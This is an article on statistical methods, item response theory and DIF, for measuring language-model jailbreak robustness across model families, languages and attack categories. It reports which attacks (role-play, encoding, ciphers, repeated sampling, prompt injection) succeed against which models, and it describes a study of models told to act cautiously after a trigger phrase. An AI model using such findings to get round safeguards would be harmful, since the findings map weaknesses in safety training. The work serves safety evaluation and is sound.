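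The internal evidence is more useful for generating hypotheses. If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, attacks that hide the harm, such as encoding, may measure one trait, while attacks that put pressure on the refusal, such as persuasion, may measure another. Galisai and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who similarly distinguish attacks that take a request outside the range of safety training from attacks that set helpfulness against safety. A tester could assign items to the two groups in advance and check whether a two-trait model predicts new responses better than a one-trait model. AHB can't be used for this test because its attacks exploit both weaknesses at once.

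### Does a robustness score assume too much?

In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, Jo and Wilson (2026) object that an ability estimate depends on a theory of what ability is, which evaluators rarely state. Under item response theory, for example, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates.

For example, suppose a test has two role-play items with a discrimination of 2 and two encoding items with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. Model C is safe only on the role-play items and model D only on the encoding items. Half the attacks succeed against each model, but the best-fitting values of θ are 0.86 for C and −0.86 for D. In a test dominated by role-play, encoding items may have low discrimination because they measure something else, and the formula would then give little weight to the failures a red-teamer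 is looking for.

Cognitive diagnostic models, which Jo and Wilson describe, combine abilities differently. They assume a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. Some require every relevant skill for a correct answer, while others require only one. An encoded request resembles the second kind, since a model responds safely if it either fails to decode the request or decodes it and refuses. Suppose a model fails to decode 30% of requests and refuses 60% of those it decodes. It is safe 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the time. If its developer makes it perfect at decoding, it is safe only 60% of the time. A single robustness score would therefore fall, even though the model still refuses the same share of the requests it decodes.

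Jo and Wilson also argue that AI systems violate an assumption these theories share, that errors are random after accounting for ability. A change of wording, system prompt or sampling settings can shift a model's answers systematically. If a jailbreak test uses only one wording per item, the analyst can't tell whether a model is vulnerable to the attack or to that wording.

The plain attack success rate is open to the same objection, because giving every item equal weight is also a theory. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best for every purpose.

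Comparing predictions can partly help in choosing between one trait and several. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark, but the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen new questions. A red-teamer who wants to know which attacks will work on a model therefore has more reason to use a multidimensional model than a buyer who wants only a ranking. Even good predictions wouldn't prove that the traits correspond to anything inside the models.

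In practice, a DIF analyst should match the models in several ways: on the number of safe responses, on a single θ, and on two traits if the data can support them. With two traits, the analyst should compare the families' averages on the second trait as well as any shifts that remain after matching. If family B is vulnerable to encoding attacks under all three methods, the finding depends little on the choice of theory. If the vulnerability appears under only one, the report should name the theory behind that method with the result.

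## What have DIF analyses of safety tests found?

Researchers have begun to use DIF methods on safety tests, but so far they have compared languages and developers, not attack categories. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful requests that models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*). Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail on different HarmBench items (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*).

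Neither test sorts its items by attack category. MultiJail, the main test that Zhang and colleagues used, consists, despite its name, of harmful requests in ten languages. Language takes the place of attack category, but the statistical problem is much the same. The analysis has to distinguish a model that is weak in general from one that is weaker in Swahili, for example, than its results in other languages predict.

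### An equation for models, prompts and languages

MultiJail has 315 requests in English, each translated into nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues sent every version ten times to each of 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The configurations are 16 models run with different sampling settings, which control how random the output is: six from Google's Gemini family, four Grok models from xAI, three GPT models, two Claude models and one from DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. On a sample of 300, its judgments matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97%.

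The equation adds three language terms to the two-parameter model:

logit P(safe) = a[(θ + λ) − (b + γ + τ)].

Zhang and colleagues write δ where this equation has λ. The letter is different here because δ already stands for the family shift.

| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | Robustness in English |
| λ | Model and language | Change in this model's robustness in this language; negative is less safe |
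| b | Prompt | Difficulty in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language for all models; positive is less safe |
| a | Prompt | Discrimination |

The three language terms are zero in English. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has b = −0.5 and a = 2. In English the logit is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the model responds safely 95% of the time. If Swahili has γ = 0.3, the chance of a safe response falls to 92%. Adding λ = −0.2 for this model in Swahili lowers it to 88%, and adding τ = 0.5 for the Swahili version of the prompt lowers it to 73%.

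τ is DIF between language versions of a prompt. Its sign is the reverse of the family shift's, and the equation multiplies it by the discrimination, so τ = 0.5 in the example corresponds to δ = −1.0. The average discrimination in MultiJail was 2.72, which makes a τ of 1 a very large shift. Because all models share the same τ, a high value in Thai means that the Thai version is unexpectedly hard for models in general. It doesn't reveal anything about a particular developer.

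λ is closer to what a red-teamer wants to know. If every model from one developer has a low λ in Thai, that family is weaker in Thai than its English results predict, just as family B was weaker against encoding. However, the equation has no term for a family's response to an individual prompt, so it can't show whether the weakness affects all Thai prompts or only a few.

### Models that are least safe in English

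Twenty-two of the 61 configurations had the most safety failures in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Earlier research had led people to expect more failures in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, and many of the GPT configurations fit that pattern. On average, λ was negative outside English for GPT and Claude and positive for Grok and DeepSeek.

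The counts overstate the strength of the evidence. Configurations of the same model differed in θ by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar failure rates, so the four DeepSeek configurations are close to a single observation. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of 16 models were least safe in English, about the same share as with all configurations included.

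Grok's pattern also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers.

| Grok configurations | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Bengali | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% | 16.6 | 0.86 |
| Eight with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 0.42 |

The gap without reasoning is five times as large in percentage points but only twice as large in logits, so the reasoning models share more of the pattern than their low failure rates suggest.

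A model could look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok with a second judge, which classified about 2% of its Javanese, Swahili and Bengali responses as comprehension failures. When those responses were excluded, Grok was unsafe 22% of the time in English and between 13% and 16% in the other three languages.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the study with 53 configurations on XSafety, a different collection of prompts. Again, 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok configurations had left it. They treat this as confirmation that the reversal isn't an artifact of one test, which seems right. It is weaker evidence about model families, since half of the Grok configurations didn't show the pattern the second time.

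Using English as the reference language also affects how the equation describes each model. Grok's non-reasoning configurations appear weak overall, with an average θ of −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations, but somewhat better outside English. With Bengali as the reference, the same models would look more robust overall and specifically weak in English. Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference and found that 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. This finding depends little on the reference language because it compares each model's results across languages.

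### Prompts that change in translation

Zhang and colleagues averaged τ by harm category across the 100 combinations of prompt and language where it was highest. Theft had the highest average, 4.02. Weapons had 2.70, discrimination 2.17 and self-harm 1.93. They conclude that the largest gaps tend to involve physical harms, and link this to earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

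One prompt, a question about hot-wiring a car, accounts for most of the result for theft. Seven of its translations have τ values among the 15 highest, from 5.03 in Italian to 8.56 in Swahili. The other 11 theft combinations average about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Child abuse has the second-highest average, at 3.90, but that is based on only two combinations.

Both categories also contain translation errors. A native speaker found that the Bengali version of the hot-wiring question asks how to warm a car. Models responded safely to it only 43% of the time, perhaps because the mistranslation looked harmless. In one of the two child abuse combinations, the Bengali translation turned "drugs" into "medicine". A developer that trained its models to refuse more Bengali requests about theft would be responding partly to a mistake in the test.

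Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of the 50 prompts with the highest τ were severely mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ over all prompts, so bad translations explain some extreme cases but not the general pattern. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ, and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

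Harm category and language together explained 8.2% of the variation in τ. The rest was specific to individual prompts, which is another reason to look at items separately before reporting a result for a whole category. Chang and colleagues similarly found that models share weaknesses to particular combinations of request and jailbreak template.

Translation causes DIF in tests unrelated to safety. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models translated versions of two capability tests, MGSM (school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (a range of academic and professional subjects). They estimated the difficulty of every question in each language and used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors.

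| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of questions with DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest share for any language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average size of shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest share on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. On MMLU, the share was 45% for science and technology and 24% for the humanities, although culturally specific subjects might be expected to cause the most trouble. These rates show that a large language effect on an individual item is normal for translated tests, so such an effect may have nothing to do with how a developer trained its models to refuse. Because the rates come from a different statistical test than the estimates of τ, they don't show whether safety prompts shift more or less than other questions.

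### Forty imperfect anchors

The estimates of τ depend on 40 anchor prompts. Zhang and colleagues first tried to choose anchors by purification, which repeatedly removes items that show DIF, but no anchors remained because no prompt was free of DIF in every language. A prompt might work the same way in English and Italian but differently in Korean.

They chose the anchors in three steps instead.

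1. Keep only prompts with a safe-response rate between 5% and 95%, because the others contain little information.
2. Calculate Lord's chi-square between English and each of the nine other languages, and average the nine results.
3. Choose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages.

For these prompts, they gave τ a prior concentrated tightly around zero rather than fixing it at exactly zero, so an anchor can shift slightly if the data strongly support it. They gave the other 275 prompts a horseshoe prior, which pulls small values toward zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged.

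Logistic regression only partly supports the choice of anchors. The median chi-square was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates, so the anchors are more stable. But each anchor still showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages on average. Adding DIF terms improved R² by nearly the same amount in both groups, with a median of 0.056 for the anchors and 0.063 for the others. If the R² measures are comparable, the typical anchor would have large DIF by the limits that Cichrová and colleagues proposed, which start at 0.021.

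Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data the same size as their own. They added a shift to between 10% and 50% of the prompts and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had one. They ran each setting 300 times. In the balanced and one-sided settings, every shift had a size of 0.46. In the mixed setting, 59% of the shifts were positive, and their sizes came from the estimates from the real data.

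| Prompts with DIF | Shifted anchors: balanced | Shifted anchors: mixed | Shifted anchors: one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts shift in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors are bad, which is worse than picking prompts at random. The mixed results are more reassuring, but the real estimates behind them depend on the same anchors, so Zhang and colleagues call this setting a self-consistency check rather than an independent validation.

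The one-sided column matters most for jailbreak tests, where shifts are likely to go in the same direction. An analyst who applied this procedure to model families could easily anchor the scale on the items that reveal a family's weakness.

### What the DIF term adds to predictions

Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response receives a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

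| Held back | Full equation | Without τ | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 (lookup table) |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 (model's average rate) |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 (lookup table) |

The lookup table contains the average safe-response rate for each prompt in each language, so it can't make predictions for a new language. The equation still predicts well there because it uses existing estimates of each model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty. τ doesn't contribute to these predictions, since estimating a prompt's shift in a language requires responses in that language.

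The lookup table predicts results for a new model family better than the equation does. The equation needs some responses from a family to place its models on the robustness scale, while the table relies only on results from the other four families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the equation is useful here for interpretation but not for prediction.

None of the three tests shows whether a family's weakness carries over to its next model, which is a red-teamer's main question about λ. An analyst could check this by holding out one Grok model and seeing whether the λ values of the other three improve the predictions for it. The existing data, with four Grok models and six Gemini models, would allow a small test of this kind.

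### One trait on MultiJail, several on HarmBench

Before fitting a single trait, θ, Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis to check that one was enough. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation the factor accounts for. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second on MultiJail and 3.31 times the second on XSafety, just above their minimum of 3. They describe one trait as well supported on MultiJail and borderline on XSafety.

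The number of responses per prompt affects such results. In simulated data with only one trait, the first component accounted for 24% of the variation when each model answered each prompt once, and 73% when each answered ten times. An analyst with one answer per prompt could therefore mistake noise for additional traits.

Stewart and colleagues reached a different conclusion about HarmBench. They used published results for 81 models on 398 items from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Two language models had scored each response, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score. The pass rate was 67%. The leaderboard's three other sets of harmful requests had pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high to compare models item by item.

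They compared statistical models by how well each predicted responses not used to fit it. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave the actual response, so lower is better. The last column converts log-loss back to a typical probability.

| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, difficulty only | 0.330 | 72% |
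| One trait, with discrimination and a minimum pass rate | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed traits | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by harm category | 0.255 | 77% |

Noise is an unlikely explanation for the extra traits here, because a trait that only described noise wouldn't improve predictions of new responses.

The table leaves out the ordinary two-parameter model with one trait, which had a log-loss of 0.470. The fitting procedure almost certainly failed, because the two-parameter model includes the difficulty-only model as a special case and should never fit its own training data worse, but it did. Dhar and colleagues found a similar problem in the same software. The software pushed discriminations toward zero, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with those from another method. The case for several traits doesn't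 depend on the bad fit, because going from one trait to three reduced the log-loss of difficulty-only models from 0.330 to 0.263.

Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-trait model because it predicts nearly as well as the seven-trait one and has fewer parameters. The traits correspond to direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlate at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlates with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a language model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorized the text during training, so it makes sense that these items behave differently.

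Much of the evidence against a single trait seems to come from the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct from embedded requests reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, although it helped in all five random splits of the data.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. MultiJail has no copyright category, and most of its prompts are short questions. A test can reveal only the traits that affect responses to its items, so neither result predicts how many traits would emerge from a test with role-play, encoding and multi-turn items.

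### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which left OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11). They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and calculated the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for each item. To set the threshold for flagging an item, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference, recorded the largest result for any item in each, and used the 95th percentile of those results. If the simulation is realistic, the chance of falsely flagging at least one item is 5%.

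Stewart and colleagues flagged 13 of the 398 items for DIF when they matched models on a single score. When they matched models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one flag was left, on an embedded request. A logistic regression check gave 17 flags with the single score and two with separate matching. Matching by harm category left two flags, both on cybercrime, where logistic regression found four.

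The drop from 13 to one is less complete than it seems. Stewart and colleagues also report results with an ordinary 5% significance threshold for each item, which should flag about 20 of 398 items by chance.

| Models matched on | Flags at the strict limit | Flags at the ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 94 |
| Score for the type of request | 1 | 50 |

With the better matching, 50 items still differ between the developers, well above the 20 expected, but each difference is too small or too uncertain to pass the strict limit.

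The decrease in flags has two possible explanations. One is that matching on the overall score creates DIF on copyright items, since two models with the same overall score may differ in how they handle copyright. This is Zieky's problem of geometry questions on an algebra test. The other is that narrower matching hides a real difference, since a developer's weakness to all embedded requests would then appear as a lower score on that trait and not as DIF. Stewart and colleagues give the same warning and don't claim that the developers are alike. Comparing the developers' average scores on each of the three traits would help decide between the explanations.

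The groups are also small. OpenAI's models passed 87% of the items and Anthropic's passed 89%. For an item that 88% of each group passes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 logits, so a shift would have to reach about 2.2 logits to exceed even the ordinary limit. That is more than three times the ETS limit for large DIF. False flags are also a risk, because the simulation treats all models as independent, which can make the limit too low when some models are related. Anthropic's 11 models include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning.

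A second comparison, between 48 closed models and 33 open ones, showed a large difference without much DIF. Closed models passed 77.6% of the items and open models 50.7%, a gap of 1.2 logits. No item exceeded the strict limit, whether the models were matched on one score, three or seven. Within the limits of this test, the open models appear to be weaker in general rather than on a few particular requests.

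### Model families and attack categories

No published study appears to have tested model families for DIF by attack category, but a few recent studies include parts of such an analysis.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic to look for unusual response patterns in one model at a time. The statistic measures how probable a model's responses are, given its estimated robustness and the difficulty of the items, so it is low when a model fails easy items and passes hard ones. The researchers told models to be extremely cautious either on their weakest harm category alone or only after a trigger phrase. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of these altered runs. A weakness to one kind of attack might also lower the statistic, but the statistic summarizes the whole response pattern and doesn't identify the items responsible.

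Two other studies let the effect of an attack differ between individual models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) fitted a logistic model to image-based jailbreaks, with a separate baseline for each prompt. In one experiment, changing the image affected Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-Thinking most and had almost no effect on GPT-4o. In another, Claude had no failures in one condition, which made the estimated size of the effect on Claude unreliable.

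*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It compared a statistical model in which the location of the hidden text affects every AI model equally with one in which the effect can differ between AI models. The second statistical model fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,351.5, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The AI models differed even more in how they handled particular injected tasks.

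*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing attack categories. The study reused 363 scenarios that 26 red-teamers had written for earlier research using six techniques, including role-play, persuasion and instructions not to refuse. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni on these scenarios in English and in a Mexican Spanish translation. Each scenario had a text-only version and one with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, producing 52,272 ratings.

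Their logistic model resembles a difficulty-only item response model. Its effect for each AI model acts like robustness, and its effect for each prompt acts like difficulty. It also has an effect for each rater. Role-play was the most effective of the five main techniques in English, but its odds of success were only 0.45 times as high in Spanish. That makes responses to role-play 0.8 logits safer in Spanish.

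The models' order also changed between languages. Attacks succeeded against Pixtral 50.5% of the time in English and 32.0% in Spanish, while Qwen's rate rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. Pixtral was 0.77 logits safer in Spanish and Qwen 0.20 logits less safe, a difference of about one logit. Even if the Spanish raters were more lenient than the English ones, that alone would have moved both models in the same direction.

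Ford and colleagues let the effect of a model vary by language and by whether the prompt had an image. They let the effect of a technique vary by language, but not by model. Their estimate for role-play is therefore an average over all four models, and it can't show whether one of them is unusually vulnerable to role-play. They have published their ratings and code, so another researcher could add the missing technique-by-model term. But the study included only one model from each developer, so the result would apply only to those four releases, not to each developer's models in general.

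## What else can look like a specific weakness?

A family shift can be large and statistically significant even if the family is no more vulnerable to the attack than other families. The judge may misclassify its responses, or the tester may have given some attacks more tries than others. Test flaws like these produce false DIF when their effect on a family differs between attack categories. If the effect is the same in every category, it mostly changes the family's estimated robustness.

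Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Testing more models doesn't fix a comparison that fails either condition, just as enrolling more patients wouldn't make it meaningful to compare three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

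### Judges that misread one family's responses

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect of judge errors with this formula:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success rate and E(ASR) is the expected rate based on the judge's labels. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe.

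In their example, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems but makes different errors on each. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) below can be calculated from the other numbers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

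The false gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.46 / 0.54) = 0.57 logits. That is 1.33 on the ETS scale, which counts as moderate DIF if it is statistically significant. If the judge made these errors only on role-play responses, system B would seem to have a specific weakness to role-play.

Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose two judges often misclassified a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable.

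Judges' errors also depend on the attack. Nonsense text added to a prompt can produce garbled responses, which some judges count as successes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had people label 500 responses from a small Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts. They found harm in 14% of the responses that one judge called jailbreaks, compared with 79% for another judge. On the 20 hardest requests, they found harm in 2 of the 97 responses that only the first judge had flagged.

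Even a judge with identical error rates for every family can create false DIF. This can happen when, for example, the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and one family is exactly one logit less robust than the reference group against every attack.

| | True rates: reference, family | Reported rates | Reported gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 50%, 73% | 50%, 68% | 0.78 |
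| Weak attack | 1%, 2.7% | 10.8%, 12.1% | 0.13 |

The family has no specific weakness, but it appears about 0.6 logits weaker against the strong attack than against the weak one. This is because most of the weak attack's reported successes are false alarms, which hide the real difference between the families.

If the analyst knows the error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

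This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A, so the false gap disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample of human-labeled responses.

The sample must include responses from each family. If the analyst applied system A's error rates to system B, the corrected rate for B would be 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 percentage points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, although the data came from exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another, where 0 is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

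The sample must also resemble the rest of the test. The MLCommons judge flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in its human-labeled sample, but only 18.65% of all responses to attacks. With these numbers, the formula would give a negative success rate. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than the average response.

To check whether a family shift comes from the judge, the analyst can have people label a random sample of responses from each family in each attack category, without knowing which model wrote them, and then repeat the DIF analysis with rates corrected using those labels. An overall agreement rate, such as the 93% and 97% in the multilingual study, is not enough, since the judge in the example was equally accurate on both systems.

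### Unequal numbers of attempts

Some testers send each jailbreak once, while others keep trying and count a request as broken if any attempt works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. One attack had a success rate of 89% after sampling eight responses per request under each of 49 settings, while the other had a rate of 31% with only one response per request. To show how much repetition alone can raise the success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with output randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The study that supplied these requests had reported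 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge.

Giving every family the same number of attempts doesn't solve the problem if the number differs between attack categories. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time against one family and 2.7% of the time against another, in every category. If the tester sends each role-play prompt once, the gap on role-play is 1.0 logits. If the tester tries each encoding prompt 100 times and counts any success, the rates become 63% and 93%, and the gap is 2.1 logits. The second family now seems to have a specific weakness to encoding of 1.1 logits, because counting any success across many attempts widens the gap in logits.

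That calculation assumes that every request is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. An attack that adds generated text to the prompt did better on the first attempt, but one that randomly changes letters had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had worked on 93% of requests and the generated text on 75%. Repetition helps an attack much more if it has a small chance on nearly every request than if it works often on some requests and almost never on the rest.

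Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they changed how many responses each attack could use per request. Against the older model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, while a fictional-scenario attack succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional-scenario attack 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

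The remedy is to save every attempt, so that the analyst can compare all families and categories on their first attempt and again at a larger common budget. The two results measure different things, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios that at least one attempt broke. In several domains, including cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely worked, but a persistent automated search could still break most scenarios. If a family shift appears at both budgets, it is hard to attribute to the number of attempts.

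### Attacks developed on one family

An attack refined against one model may work unusually well on related models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak transfers depends on its strength against the original model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. Models from the same family are likely to have similar representations.

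Feng and colleagues' results may include an example. The generator behind their added-text attack was trained on Llama 3 8B. Under one of their two judges, the attack worked within 1,000 attempts on 99% of requests to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and 72% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, a gap of 4.0 logits. Random letter changes, which were not tuned to either model, worked about equally well on both (88% and 89%). A DIF analysis would therefore show Llama as extremely weak to added text. To learn whether this comes from Llama or from the generator, a tester would need a similar generator trained on another model family.

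Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more directly in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran several attack methods on 200 HarmBench requests, using four small development models: two Llamas, a Gemma and an OLMo. They kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most development models, then tested them on held-out models. The average success rate there was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random. In a larger test, the prompts succeeded more often on 10 of 13 held-out models than they did on average on the development models, so they clearly also worked on models they weren't developed on.

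They also removed one family at a time from the development models, rebuilt the benchmark and retested that family's held-out relatives.

| Family removed | Held-out relative | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | −0.03 |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0% | 5.6% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | −0.17 |
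| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.21 |

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias toward the development families. All four changes are in the direction such a bias would produce, but they are smaller than 0.43 logits, the threshold below which ETS treats a difference as negligible. They may not reflect family ties, because the benchmark generally became less effective with fewer development models. A fairer test would check whether relatives of the removed family change more than unrelated models.

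The result is reassuring about tests that select prompts on several model families, but it is weak evidence about tests developed on one. Selecting prompts on a single model can make that model look unusually vulnerable by chance. Suppose 100 prompts each have a 50% chance of working on each of two models, and the tester keeps the 50 or so that worked on the first. In the saved responses, all of these prompts worked on the first model and about half worked on the second. If the tester runs them again, about half will work on each model.

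Testers should therefore discard the responses they used for selection and record which model each attack came from. If the attacks come from several model families, the analyst can compare each family's results on its own attacks with its results on other families' attacks. If a family is weak to role-play only when the prompts came from its own models, the cause is the origin of the prompts.

### Models that cannot read the request

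A model that can't decode a disguised request can't comply with it, so the test records a safe response. Suppose families A and B both refuse 80% of the harmful requests they understand, but A decodes 30% of encoded requests and B decodes 90%. Encoding attacks then succeed against A 6% of the time and against B 18% of the time. This gap is 1.2 logits, the same size as family B's encoding weakness in the four-category example, even though the two families are equally good at refusing requests they understand.

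Even models from the same developer can differ greatly in how well they decode ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put exam questions about biology and other sciences into jailbreaks, many of which used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not, and Haiku failed mainly at the decoding stage. In a jailbreak test, those failures would count in Haiku's favor.

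Unlike a judge's mistake, this gap reflects a real difference in risk, because an attacker can get more from family B today. But it would mislead a developer about the cause. More refusal training might help B, but B's training is no worse than A's, and A will lose its protection when its next model learns to decode.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations. It measured how well four models decoded harmless and harmful prompts and how often they refused each. For two encodings that the models couldn't read, the decoding score was 0.00 and the refusal rate was close to 100% on both kinds of prompt. A test with only harmful prompts would have recorded nearly perfect safety. The harmless prompts also expose a family that refuses any encoded text, which would be a case of the refusal strictness found in the factor analysis.

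A model may understand a request and still give a vague or evasive response, so *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of requests written in a different script, tests comprehension separately from the response. With such a test, the analyst can limit the DIF analysis to requests that every model family can decode, much as the multilingual study excluded Grok's failures to understand requests.

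A model can also look less safe because it misunderstands requests. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of Vicuna's responses to requests in languages with little training data and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A judge that looks only for refusals would count these as successful attacks. More capable judges may still accept responses that are wrong or irrelevant. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) rechecked small samples of "successful" responses from three datasets and found that 22% to 51% failed its tests of accuracy and usefulness.

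### System prompts and other settings

A system prompt is a standing instruction, such as a role or a tone of voice, that the model receives before the user's message. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested seven older open models without a system prompt and with each of five prompts describing personalities. The researchers built three kinds of attack against the models when they had no system prompt, then reused those attacks unchanged with the personality prompts.

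A system prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, a change of 4.2 logits. The same prompt raised the success rate of a second attack by 4 percentage points and did not change that of the third. If a tester had used this system prompt only with the first attack, Llama 2 would have seemed to have a large specific weakness to that attack.

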